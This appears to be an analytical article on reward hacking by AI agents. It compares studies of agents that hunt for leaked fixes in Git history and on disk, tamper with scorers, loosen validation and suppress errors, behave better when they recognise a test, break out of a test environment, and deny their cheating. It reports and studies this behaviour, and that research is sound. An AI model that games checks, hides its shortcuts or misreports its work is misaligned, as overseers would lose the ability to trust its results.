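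The last step, setting a hack's reward to zero, changes what the model learns from it. Suppose six of 16 attempts at a task pass, two of them by copying a leaked fix. Without that step, GRPO, which Xiaomi also used, reinforces the copies as strongly as the honest solutions, since both score above the group's average of 0.375. With the copies' reward set to zero, the average drops to 0.25 and the copies fall below it, so training discourages them.

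Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. Xiaomi's team says the training examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure, so it is hard to tell how much each step contributed.

The search ended with no exploits found in the final versions of these environments, so the known exploits probably no longer work. But one agent with limited methods and time could have missed others. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a certain flaw in each search, it will miss the flaw three times in a row 73% of the time.

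The model in training may also find exploits that the search agent can't. Defended Go programs resisted the attacks they had trained against but lost to new adversaries, and a model trained to earn reward is in effect a new adversary. Xiaomi's team expected this, so they continued the audits. Even a hacking rate of 1%, well under the 2% ceiling, would mean 250 hacks in each training step of about 25,000 attempts, and the auditors can count only the hacks they recognise.

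Outside testers may have found leaks that the search missed. Gui cites a 2026 post by the testing company Vals AI, *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. If those tasks had passed the search, it missed many leaks. But Vals AI may have tested a different set of tasks, since Xiaomi also released environments for other researchers.

Removing leaked answers doesn't stop a model from passing tests with bad code. In a comparison by Xiaomi's team, models trained without a grader that compared the quality of solutions increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened validation checks and changed settings just for the evaluation.

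### Looking for answers that aren't there

A model that has learned to look for leaked fixes may keep looking where there are none. Gui's investigation, published in November 2026, tested this with eight models from Chinese developers and Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from large projects, namely Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits from the Git history and blocked the network. The agents could read files but not change them.

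Gui sorted the attempts to find an answer into three levels of severity. The lowest was looking at later commits through ordinary Git commands, the next was searching Git's internal storage, and the highest was searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui didn't count remembering a fix from training as an attempt.

On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model made such an attempt. The other two tasks, correcting an email address in a file header and adding a label for an image format, were among the easiest. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy of the project. It checked the branches, looked for deleted commits, tried the network and searched the disk, and when none of these worked, it wrote its own plan.

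The models differed widely in how many tasks they made attempts on. One of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks involved a build failure, which gave every model a good reason to inspect installed packages. On the other nine, the two MiniMax models made attempts on eight tasks each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash on five, and GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6 Flash on three. Kimi K2.7 made none. Claude Opus 4.8 made none on any of the 20 tasks, apart from inspecting packages for the build failure. The result for MiMo-V2.6 Flash suggests that Xiaomi's precautions didn't remove the behavior, even if they kept it from being rewarded.

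These counts may overstate how often the behaviour occurs. Excluding Claude, 35 of the 72 model-task pairs across those nine tasks (49%) include an attempt. But a pair counts if any of its three runs contains an attempt. If every run had a 20% chance of containing one, about 49% of pairs would be affected. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke hacking, and the most severe level includes commands as ordinary as listing the system's header files.

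Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The figures from Zhang and colleagues make that plausible, since their model earned much of its reward that way. But Gui didn't examine how any of the models were trained, and a model could also have picked up the habit from human examples, since many programmers look up existing fixes at work.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

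Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar, 6 December) that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Gray Swan's researchers write their own test scenarios and keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. They tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, they ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table shows the rates that Faisal and InternetUA took from the tracker, along with the tracker's rates for three more models.

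| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, but ranking above rivals doesn't show that either company's models have improved. Google's Gemini 4 models both cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which hints at progress over time, though the models may differ in other ways too. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models.

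Gray Swan tests finished models, so its figures don't show why the models differ. Cleaner environments and better rewards are plausible causes. Gui's results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't look for leaks, while most models from Moonshot and Z.ai did, and InternetUA lists open models from those two developers among the worst in Gray Swan's test. But the detailed accounts of leaks and repairs come from Xiaomi and from Zhang and colleagues, not from OpenAI or Anthropic.

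Anthropic may also have changed what its models train on. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the data. The account is second-hand, and any link to the low rates is a guess.

The remaining explanation is that some models recognise a test and behave better in it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

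On a larger set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave the two models the same score. peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a Terminal Bench task with a flaw nobody had planted, and the model exploited it. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 misreported its work and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

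Of these explanations, test recognition therefore has the most direct evidence, but only for one model. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added sentence, so test recognition can't be the full explanation unless Fable 5.2 often recognised the test without being told. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched harder for the fix after deciding that it was in a benchmark. Private scenarios like Gray Swan's prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from noticing that a situation looks like a test.

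MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, had concluded in September that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Gray Swan's ranking is compatible with this, because a low rate of cheating in a few models is little evidence about the general trend or about how sophisticated the remaining cheating is.

### Selective reports, missing totals and different definitions

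Developers choose what to disclose. Zhang and colleagues published a rate for one early run, and Xiaomi published an upper limit for its final one. A developer that reports no leaks may have clean environments or may not have looked. Dramatic cases are more likely to become public, as when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Asking the models doesn't supply the missing information, because most of the five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

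*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 217 of which a language model labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these incidents. The collection also can't be used to calculate how often agents reward hack, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without complaint or how many hacks the users never noticed.

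Even when the total is known, the rate of cheating depends on whether it is measured against all runs or only those that passed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so cheating produced 15.4% of all results, or 37.1% of the passes. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from one benchmark and 3.4% of successful runs in another study, but they also covered different models and used different methods. With the strictest warning, the overall rate of cheating in Kouremetis's runs fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under a warning than without one, and the models that still cheated turned from searching the web to probing the test system.

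The sources also disagree about what counts as reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for models that settle on unintended, high-scoring solutions during training, and treats loopholes in evaluations as a related problem. Gui counts searches that found nothing and so earned nothing. Gray Swan counts the case of the agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, which would probably be labelled a destructive action in the collection of user complaints.
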